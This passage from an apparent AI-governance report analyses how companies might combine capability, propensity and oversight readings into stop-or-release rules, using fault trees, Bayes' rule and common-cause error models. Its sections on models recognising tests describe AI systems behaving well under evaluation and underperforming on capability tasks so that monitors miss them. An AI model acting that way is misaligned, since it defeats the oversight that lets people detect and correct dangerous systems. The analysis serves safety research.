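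The agency had reasons for loosening its oversight. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites clear evidence that reactors have performed better since the system began in 2000, and describes a wider set of changes that cut routine inspection hours by 38%. No plant escaped Column 3 because of the new table. In the assessments for 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Even so, a good record under the old rule is only weak evidence that the new one is strict enough, because the old rule may have helped produce that record.

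A change to xAI's safety policy looks worse. The draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final policy without them. Stelling and colleagues, who report this sequence, don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds. But the thresholds can't have constrained the company if it dropped them soon after a model crossed them.

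This kind of rewriting is more embarrassing when a company publishes its changes. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. It could still change a rule and release a model before outsiders find out. A stricter promise would be to judge every model by the rules in force when its testing began.

Fixed rules also need a way to handle cases that nobody foresaw, and the NRC has a good one. Its staff may respond more strongly or more mildly than the table prescribes, but only if the agency's most senior staff official approves. That official must inform the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the reasons. The staff must then consider whether the rules should change in light of the case. They may not use a deviation to move the plant to a different column, so its public rating stays the same even when the response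 is milder.

AI companies could adopt the same procedure and make it easier to override the table in favour of caution than in favour of release. In the invented example, a committee that could only add restrictions might stop more safe models, but it could not lower the detection rate below the 0.896 that the rule achieves alone.

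## Calculating a risk estimate from a causal model

A fixed rule makes it harder for a committee to explain away bad results, but someone still has to choose its weights and cut-offs. Those described so far rest mostly on judgement. With a causal model, people can instead derive them by setting out how the harm would come about, estimating how likely each step is, and calculating how much each reading should change their view of the risk.

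*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that calculating a risk estimate requires both scenarios, which trace the path from a source of danger to a harm, and estimates of how likely and how severe each scenario is. It points out that most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what models can do. A capability score is one input to a risk model, so a company that measures only capabilities hasn't estimated risk.

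### Fault trees

Nuclear engineers have calculated risk from causal models on a large scale since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a first mishap and branches forward depending on whether each safeguard works, while a fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. In 1979, a chain of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The trees were well suited to modelling this kind of accident, which older methods had struggled to predict.

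Analysts build a fault tree in four steps, shown here for an invented AI model in its first year of use:

1. They write the harm at the top: the model escapes control and does serious damage.
2. They list the direct causes. If the harm needs all of them, they join them with an AND gate, and if any one is enough, they use an OR gate. This harm needs an AND gate, because the model must be able to do the damage, be inclined to do it, and meet no one who stops it.
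3. They break each cause down in the same way. Nobody stops the model if the monitors miss what it does, or if they catch it but people respond too slowly. Either is enough, so this is an OR gate.
4. They give each cause at the bottom a probability and work upwards. If the causes are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate gives 1 minus the chance that none of them happens.

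Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model can do the damage, a 10% chance that it is inclined to, a 20% chance that the monitors miss the attempt and a 10% chance that people respond too slowly. The chance that nobody stops the attempt is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The chance of the harm is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.014, or 1.4%.

The tree also shows which improvement would reduce the risk most. Halving the chance that monitors miss the behaviour lowers the risk to 0.95%, while halving the chance of a slow response lowers it only to 1.2%. The importance of monitoring follows from its place in the tree, so nobody had to decide it separately. Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the harm. This tree has two, and both include ability and inclination.

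With an AND gate, the risk estimate can rise when only one input changes, whereas a conjunctive rule requires every reading to cross a threshold. For example, if testers become certain that the model can do the damage, the estimate doubles to 2.8%, even though nothing else has changed.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can also represent causes whose effects depend on one another. Each factor is a point in a diagram, and an arrow from one factor to another means that the first affects how likely the second is. Each factor has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the factors that point to it. When someone enters new evidence, the network recalculates the other probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

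Suppose that 10% of AI models are inclined to misbehave, and that a propensity test flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. A model that passes the test then has a 2.4% chance of being inclined to misbehave. The causal model can also include a factor for whether the AI model can tell that it is being tested. If it can, and it is inclined to misbehave, it behaves so well that the test flags only 10% of such models, the same share as for harmless ones. Passing the test is then no evidence that the model is harmless, so the chance stays at 10%.

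Once someone has drawn the arrow and estimated the probability table, the network always discounts the pass, whereas a committee might forget to. Touzet and colleagues like that auditors can examine the assumptions in such networks, but they warn that the arrows themselves are a strong assumption and difficult to validate.

### From three readings to a probability

Bayes' rule can also turn the three readings in the running example into a probability that a model is dangerous. Each reading still flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous. This is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the readings.

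The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that a model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe. The prior odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 1 to 49. We multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of each reading, which is the chance that a dangerous model produces that result divided by the chance that a safe one does. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8 for an alarm and 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 2/9 for a silent reading. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the readings err independently.

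| Readings that cross | Odds of danger | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/49 × (2/9)³ = 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| One | 1/49 × 8 × (2/9)² = 0.008 | 0.8% |
| Two | 1/49 × 8² × 2/9 = 0.29 | 22% |
| Three | 1/49 × 8³ = 10.4 | 91% |

A model with one alarm is less likely to be dangerous than a model that nobody has tested, because the two silent readings outweigh the alarm. This result depends on how strongly a silent reading indicates safety. The main argument for the disjunctive rule was that tests are bad at showing that an ability is absent. If each reading caught only half of the dangerous models, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 5 and a silent reading a ratio of 5/9. One alarm and two silent readings would then raise the chance of danger from 2% to about 3%.

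The method is closely related to a composite score, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, each alarm adds 3 points and each silent reading subtracts about 2.2. But these weights come from the readings' error rates, so people can use evidence to argue about them.

### How the cost of a mistake determines the rule

The probability that a model is dangerous isn't enough to decide whether to stop it. As before, the decision also depends on R, which is how many times worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to stop a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, going ahead has an expected loss of p × R and stopping has an expected loss of 1 − p, measured in units of the loss from stopping a safe model. The company should therefore stop the model if R is greater than (1 − p) ÷ p. This assumes that stopping a dangerous model prevents the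 whole loss.

With one alarm, for example, (1 − p) ÷ p is about 124, so one alarm justifies stopping only if a miss is more than 124 times as bad as a needless stop. Repeating this for each row gives the best rule for every value of R:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.1 | Never stop |
| About 0.1 to 3.4 | Stop if all three readings cross |
| About 3.4 to 124 | Stop if at least two cross |
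| About 124 to 4,500 | Stop if any one crosses |
| Above about 4,500 | Always stop |

People who argue for different logical rules may therefore agree about how AI causes harm and how good the tests are, and disagree only about how bad a miss would be.

The last row shows that the disjunctive rule isn't the most cautious option. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, three silent readings aren't enough to clear a model. Someone who compares a lasting loss of control with a few weeks of delay could easily arrive at a ratio that high. They would have to hold back every model until they had better evidence. A fourth silent reading, equally good and independent of the others, would be enough to clear a model at any ratio up to about 20,000.

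The prior and both error rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The earlier limits of seven and 250, for example, come from assuming that 1% of models are dangerous. Only the prior varies in the next table.

| Prior chance of danger | "All three" is best up to | "Two of three" is best up to | "Any one" is best up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 35 | 1,260 | 45,000 |
| 2% | 3.4 | 124 | 4,500 |
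| 20% | 0.3 | 10 | 365 |

Suppose three managers agree that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but each uses a different prior from the table. The first should act only after all three readings, the second after two, and the third after any one. No one has data that could settle which prior is right for loss of control.

Bayes' rule can also justify treating the measures unequally. Suppose the oversight measure flags only 2% of safe models, while the other two still flag 10%. An alarm from oversight alone then means a 3.9% chance of danger, compared with 0.7% for an alarm from capability alone. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should stop when the chance of danger is above 2%. It should therefore stop if oversight alone raises an alarm, or if capability and propensity both do. A composite score gives the same rule if oversight has a weight of 2, the other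 two measures have a weight of 1 each, and the cut-off is 2. Oversight gets more weight because it raises fewer false alarms.

### Bands in place of precise numbers

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to make such estimates usable when data are scarce. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace paths from these to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool then combines the results into a report card.

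The estimates are broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little history to support exact probabilities. As Touzet and colleagues describe the method, it has six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and assessors estimate likelihood with a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

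Bands show uncertainty better than decimals do, but they may be too wide to determine which rule is best. If each of the three factors has a tenfold range, their product has a thousandfold range. In the example, the cost ratios at which "two of three" and "always stop" become the best rules differ by a factor of about 1,300, so an error of that size in the prior could change the best rule from a lenient one to an outright ban.

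Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why fault trees alone may not be enough. An engineer can split a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails and combine the figures. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. It can also fail in ways that no one drew on the diagram, and its behaviour changes when developers retrain it. Broad bands allow for imprecise numbers but don't reveal failure paths missing from the tree.

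### SaferAI's model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI, the organisation behind the paired risk and control indicators, has put numbers into nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. The most thoroughly estimated one covers ransomware attacks on small businesses by moderately skilled attackers. It calculates

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

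The chance of success is itself a product, with one factor for each main step of an attack. The modellers first estimated every input for attackers without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the inputs would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. According to Touzet and colleagues, the experts see hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and judge how likely an attacker is to complete a given step with an AI that can solve them. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies paid people to find.

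The experts gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for a single scenario, so SaferAI also tested whether language models could stand in for experts. The models gave probabilities reasonably close to the experts', but more conservative estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers.

The estimated median damage rose as AI improved, and so did the uncertainty. The damage estimate was much more sensitive to scores on BountyBench than on Cybench, probably because BountyBench is harder and more realistic. That is a reason to give BountyBench more weight in a composite score instead of weighting the two equally. The steps at which attackers were most likely to fail also changed as AI improved, so a company would have to keep revising its weights.

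The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, which they won't be if, for instance, profitable attacks attract more attackers. It also assumes that defences stay the same. SaferAI has not yet checked the model against real incidents, and it warns against basing decisions directly on the estimates.

Critics have questioned whether the detail helps, since an expert assessing a new AI model could estimate the yearly damage directly and might allow for things the formula leaves out, such as governments stepping in. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, and using the modellers' formula hides that disagreement. SaferAI replies that narrow questions are easier to answer and ensure that everyone has the same scenario in mind. It hasn't tested which method predicts better. A sensible company would ask for both estimates and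 investigate any large gap between them.

Loss of control is much harder to model this way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) notes that cyber modellers have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of intelligence about attackers. Loss of control has no such catalogue and no past catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate, and propensity tests are too immature to supply reliable inputs. SaferAI plans a more qualitative approach for this risk.

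### Risk thresholds

A company that trusted its estimates could use a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A risk threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. If a company stops a model whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%, it is treating a failure to stop a dangerous model as 99 times as bad as stopping a safe one.

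Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, preferred limits on risk in principle to limits on capability. A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, while capability is only a proxy for harm. A capable model may do little harm if few people want to misuse it or society is well prepared. A risk threshold also lets a regulator hold different dangers to the same standard and leaves companies free to find cheaper ways of meeting it. Setting the limit before estimating the risk is also a form of precommitment.

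They objected mainly on practical grounds, because there were few past incidents to learn from and researchers understood too little about why AI systems fail. A strict threshold would also reward companies for producing low estimates, and uncertain methods would make those estimates hard to dispute. One remedy they suggested was to ask different assessors about different steps.

They therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The capability thresholds would be derived from an acceptable level of risk and a model of the paths to harm, like the paired indicators that Campos and colleagues proposed the following year. The company would then base its decisions mainly on tests for the capabilities that would push the risk over the limit. Risk estimates could also inform a decision directly, but they shouldn't settle it until they became more reliable.

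The range of risks a threshold covers matters as much as its level. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A company with a separate limit for each path to loss of control could stay just under every limit and still run a large total risk.

Later proposals for risk estimates are more ambitious, but they haven't removed the objection. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the models and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues want decision-makers to consider their risk levels alongside other evidence.

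Touzet and colleagues also reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that none relies on probabilities alone. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Fixed requirements like these work as vetoes, since a low calculated risk can't make up for failing one.

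The researchers want the same combination for AI, with guarantees against the most severe harms. They concede this isn't possible yet, because nobody can list all the accidents a general-purpose model might cause or prove that the model would withstand them. A company could still adopt simpler vetoes, such as refusing to run an agent without working monitoring, regardless of the risk its model calculates.

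### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Many safety engineers criticize fault trees because they trace harm back to failures of individual parts, while accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. Suppose a monitor reliably reports problems within 30 minutes, as its specification requires, and staff always respond promptly. If an AI agent can do irreversible damage in ten minutes, the company can lose control without any part having failed.

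Carlucci and colleagues looked for such problems in an imagined AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They based the company on what real developers have published and on current law. They used one of their methods to map who controls what, and found about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents named someone who could expand an agent's use before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. They also described reviews of individual code changes, but assigned no one to check the combined effect of those changes. Real companies may have filled these gaps privately. But a fault tree built from component failures would leave out any risk that arises because nobody was assigned a job.

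Methods like this can find hazards, but they don't calculate how likely those hazards are. Different analysts can also reach different results from the same documents, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* uses a related method and says that its framework isn't meant to determine whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems.

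Touzet and colleagues accept the objection to studying parts in isolation, so they use models that represent how the parts affect one another. In a Bayesian network, for instance, the chance that staff stop an agent in time can depend on both the agent's speed and the delay in monitoring. Touzet and colleagues also include the systems engineers' own method among the tools for building scenarios, so an analyst could use it to find the interactions and then estimate their probabilities.

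This works well for interactions that someone has noticed. The fault tree at the start of this section included slow responses only because its author thought of them. If the tree had left out a separate path to the same harm with a probability of 2%, the true risk would have been about 3.4%, more than double the calculated 1.4%. More precise estimates for the paths already in the tree would not have revealed the error.

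## Whether the measures are independent

Counting several readings as separate evidence when one cause can make them all wrong makes a risk estimate too low, as does leaving a path out of a fault tree. In the running example, the disjunctive rule misses 0.8% of dangerous models only if the errors in the three readings are independent.

### Why readings move together

Some tests share content. If a company runs two coding benchmarks, the second gives mostly the same information as the first, so two bad results are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

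Scores on tests with different content can also move together because they have a common cause. A model that becomes better at planning will probably complete longer tasks, find more software flaws and hide its mistakes more skilfully. If all of these make it more dangerous, the joint rise in scores correctly indicates greater risk.

A shared flaw in the testing is more worrying. Suppose one AI model grades every test and fails to detect a certain kind of sabotage. All the readings will then look good, and their agreement will make people more confident in a wrong answer. The same can happen if the model being evaluated detects the test.

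### Correlated scores and shared mistakes

A decision rule's performance depends on whether the measures miss the same dangerous models and raise false alarms on the same safe ones. The usual check instead tests whether, across many models, those that do badly on one measure also do badly on another.

Readings can be correlated across models even when their errors are independent. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and the three readings err independently. Any two of them still have a correlation of 0.49 across models, because both respond to real danger. If only 1% of models are dangerous, the correlation between the same two readings is 0.05.

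A low correlation between the measures is not reassuring either, because they can still share a failure. Suppose a common cause keeps all three measures from flagging 10% of dangerous models. If 1% of models are dangerous, this raises the correlation across models only from 0.05 to 0.06, which nobody would notice, but the disjunctive rule misses about 13 times as many dangerous models as it would without the common cause.

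Researchers can measure shared mistakes directly only in cases where they know the right answer. They have such cases for AI graders and forecasters, but not for loss of control.

### The effective number of readings

If n readings are equally noisy and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent readings:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

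The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each reading has error variance v, the average of n independent readings has variance v ÷ n. If the errors have correlation r, the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. The effective number is the number of independent readings whose average would have that same variance.

Three readings whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other are worth only 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 independent readings. Adding more readings of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed the equivalent of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, independent readings.

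### A common cause in the running example

Suppose again that something silences all three readings in 10% of dangerous cases, and that each reading still detects 80% of dangerous models overall. In the other 90% of cases, each must then detect 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 89% and miss one in nine. If those remaining misses are independent, the disjunctive rule's miss rate is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101

or 10.1%, compared with 0.8% before. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so even a hundred such readings would miss 10%.

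| Rule | Detection rate, independent errors | Detection rate, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| All three | 51.2% | 63.2% |

The conjunctive rule improves because the readings now tend to miss the same models, so one reading is less likely to block an alarm that the other two would have raised. The disjunctive rule loses most of its advantage. If safe models are unaffected and 1% of models are dangerous, moving from "two of three" to "any one" now causes about 810 needless stops for each extra dangerous model caught, up from about 250.

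A composite score can't rescue the silenced models either, since three readings that all look safe add up to a total that looks safe.

The effect on the Bayes estimate is stranger. The table uses the earlier prior of 2%.

| Readings that cross | Chance of danger, independent errors | Chance of danger, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.28% |
| One | 0.8% | 0.25% |
| Two | 22% | 15% |
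| Three | 91% | 93% |

Three silent readings are now much weaker evidence of safety, and a model with one alarm is slightly less likely to be dangerous than a model with none. The common cause would have silenced all three readings, so a single alarm shows that it wasn't present and that people can trust the two silent readings. A real common cause might silence only some of the readings, and then this reversal could disappear.

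With independent errors, the disjunctive rule is the best choice if a miss is between 124 and 4,500 times as bad as a needless stop, but with the common cause it is never the best. "Two of three" is then best for ratios from about 6 to 350. Above about 400, the company should hold back every model, because the absence of alarms from these readings isn't enough evidence that a model is safe. If a fourth reading with the same weakness also raised no alarm, the chance of danger would still be about 0.3%.

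Shared mistakes on safe models can also make a unanimous alarm weak evidence. Suppose an overly strict grader makes all three readings raise a false alarm on the same 5% of safe models, while each reading's overall false-alarm rate stays at 10% and errors on dangerous models are independent. The false-alarm rate of the "all three" rule then rises from 0.1% to 5%, and the chance that a model is dangerous when all three raise an alarm falls from 91% to 17%.

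These results also show that the effective-number formula can understate how often a disjunctive rule misses dangerous models. In the common-cause example, the errors on dangerous models have a correlation of 0.44, so the formula counts 20 readings as 2.1 independent ones. A disjunctive rule with 2.1 independent readings would miss about 3% of dangerous models, but the actual figure is 10%. The formula describes how noisy an average of the readings is, whereas a disjunctive rule needs only one reading to work, so its miss rate depends on how often they all fail at once.

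### Safety tests that track general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known check for a shared driver. For each of 26 chat models, it combined the capability scores into one general score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those scores. It then correlated the general score with results on safety benchmarks. The table shows some of the correlations. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

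| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

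For comparison, the researchers cite a correlation of 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university admission tests. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked capability. A company that included ETHICS in a composite score would therefore tend to rate a more capable model as safer, even if the model had only become better at answering questions.

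Those models are now old, but newer work partly confirms the result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked models as similarly as two benchmarks for the same capability did. Some benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were also more strongly linked to capability than to one another, though the link was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

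Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ's questions describe an ambiguous situation, and the right answer is often that nobody can tell. A model can therefore fail because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

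Measures can also be correlated because they share a trend over time. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) shows that capability scores rise together, and steeply, with release date, and it adjusts for date before testing whether benchmarks measure the same thing. Without that adjustment, two unrelated skills would look related because newer models are better at both.

But safety measures are not all correlated. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a small number of underlying traits. One trait explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. A single safety score would therefore combine refusal strictness and truthfulness, which were almost unrelated.

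### Nearly identical rankings in the Systemic Risk Index

The correlations are much higher in the Systemic Risk Index, the public score that tests models on four risks from the EU's Code. Emmerson and colleagues publish scores for nine AI developers on each risk. From these one can calculate how closely the risks move together:

| Pair of risks | Correlation across nine developers |
|---|---|
| Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) and cyberattacks | 0.97 |
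| Weapons and loss of control | 0.95 |
| Cyberattacks and loss of control | 0.95 |
| Loss of control and harmful manipulation | 0.93 |
| Weapons and harmful manipulation | 0.92 |
| Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | 0.85 |

A developer that scores well on one risk nearly always scores well on the others, and the average correlation is 0.93. The formula needs the correlation between errors, but the scores may be correlated because developers that train their models carefully are safer in all four respects. It would therefore be a mistake to put 0.93 into the formula and conclude that the four risks count as about 1.06 readings.

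A flaw in the shared testing pipeline could produce the same pattern. The same AI model writes the simulated workplace scenarios for all four risks, and the same two AI graders score the answers. If the graders favour a certain style of refusal, developers whose models refuse in that style will score better on several risks at once. Nine developers are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, got a very different result from agent-safety benchmarks, which test or judge AI systems that act on their own. They ran each benchmark with its official code and scoring method. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, and the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. These benchmarks also measure more varied behaviour, such as spotting danger in a record of someone else's actions and refusing to carry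 out harmful tasks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a shared pipeline.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can be misleading. With seven models, two of their measures had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18, it was at least 0.5, either positive or negative. Chance would rarely produce a correlation of 0.95 across nine developers, but the exact figures in the table could easily change as developers release new models.

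### Graders that make the same mistakes

Researchers can directly test whether AI graders make the same mistakes by giving them questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on nine AI models that graded the same 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

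Those 51 items are the real-world equivalent of the common cause in the example. A company that accepted every unanimous verdict would have accepted all 51 errors.

Other panels show the same problem to varying degrees:

| Source | Number of graders | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
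| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

These graders judged ordinary tasks, such as labelling products for online shops, so the figures may not apply to tests of sabotage or deception.

Models from different companies share mistakes too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forecast 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Overlapping training data may explain part of the remaining correlation.

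The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. The result is from early 2025, and researchers would have to repeat it with current models. If it still holds, then as companies come to depend more on AI monitors, those monitors will become more likely to miss the same problems.

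Desai and colleagues examined whether pairs of benchmarks rank models alike because they share a subject or because they share a scoring method. When they distinguished only between tests graded by an AI model and all other tests, a shared scoring method strongly predicted similar rankings, while a shared subject did not predict them at all. When they distinguished three scoring methods, both predicted similar rankings, but the scoring method was still the stronger predictor.

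### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use could distort its propensity, capability and oversight readings. It might behave well in tests and hold back on capability tasks, and oversight would look good because monitors would have no misbehaviour to miss.

Models are fairly good at telling the difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They measured success by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best:

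| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

All three developers have since announced newer models, so the current figures may be higher.

This is hard to measure, though. Li and colleagues found that which model had produced a record of real use explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the record seemed. Records written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them. The researchers also had to choose different questions for each model, because wording that worked well for one could do little better than chance for another.

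*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one recent finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and another that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

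However, models don't always say what they have noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished internally between test prompts and prompts from real use. Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which adjusting such internal signals changed the models' safety-related behaviour. So recognising a test can affect behaviour in some models, but nobody knows how often it would hide a dangerous model. The 10% in the example represents this unknown share.

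A model's recognition that it is being tested can also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining was sensible if recognition might have affected the results, because more tests of the same kind would have had the same weakness.

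### Grouping duplicates before weighting

The simplest remedy is to group tests that measure the same thing, average the results within each group, and then combine the group averages. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. If a composite score gave these two tests and TruthfulQA equal weight, refusal would make up two thirds of the score. Averaging the two refusal tests first would give refusal and truthfulness half each.

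Some related tests should be left out of the average. The same study included a benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Its correlations with the two refusal tests were between −0.67 and −0.77, because strict models do well on the refusal tests and badly on this benchmark. Averaging all three would hide whether a model refuses too much or too little.

Grouping correlated tests stops a composite score from counting the same evidence twice, but it can't identify dangerous models that every test misses. It also relies on correlations across models, which reveal little about whether tests share mistakes. Two tests of unrelated skills would go into separate groups even if the same faulty grader scored both. A low correlation also doesn't make a test worth including, since a test that produced random numbers wouldn't correlate with any other test.

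### Choosing tests with different weaknesses

A company can do more about shared flaws by choosing readings that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Using graders from different companies helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, graders' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, 21 graders would count as 1.8 independent graders at the higher correlation and 2.7 at the lower one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

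Changing the kind of evidence helps more. Fixed answer keys or computer logs can replace some AI graders, and records of real use don't depend on a model mistaking a test for reality. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which Li and colleagues recommend as a complement because it doesn't require asking the model anything. Outsiders usually can't examine the internal activity of commercial models. Records of real use exist only after someone has started using the model, which is a reason to begin with limited internal use.

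Suppose the company in the example replaces one of its three readings with an equally good one that the common cause can't affect. The disjunctive rule's miss rate falls from 10.1% to 2.2%. Even if the new reading detects only half of all dangerous models, the miss rate falls to 5.6%. Adding a fourth reading with the same weakness as the original three would lower it only to 10.0%. A mediocre test with a different weakness can therefore reduce the miss rate more than another good test of the same kind, but companies that choose tests by their individual quality will tend to overlook the mediocre one.

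### Adding a term for common causes

Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Three pumps are much less safe than they look if one flood can stop them all, so engineers add the shared failure to the fault tree as a separate cause. In a simple version, the beta-factor model, β is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting every component. If each of three components fails with probability q, the chance that all three fail is approximately

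β × q + ((1 − β) × q)³

In the common-cause example, q is 0.2 and half of each reading's misses come from the common cause, so β is 0.5. The formula gives 0.1 + 0.1³ = 0.101, the same 10.1% as before. The table shows how the disjunctive rule's miss rate depends on β.

| Share of misses with a common cause, β | Miss rate with 3 readings | Miss rate with 10 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | under 0.001% |
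| 0.05 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Even a β of 0.05 doubles the miss rate with three readings, and with ten readings almost all of the miss rate comes from the common cause. Leaving β out of an estimate amounts to assuming it is zero, which is hard to defend given the evidence on graders. A company could instead run a sensitivity analysis with several values of β, as it would for disputed weights.

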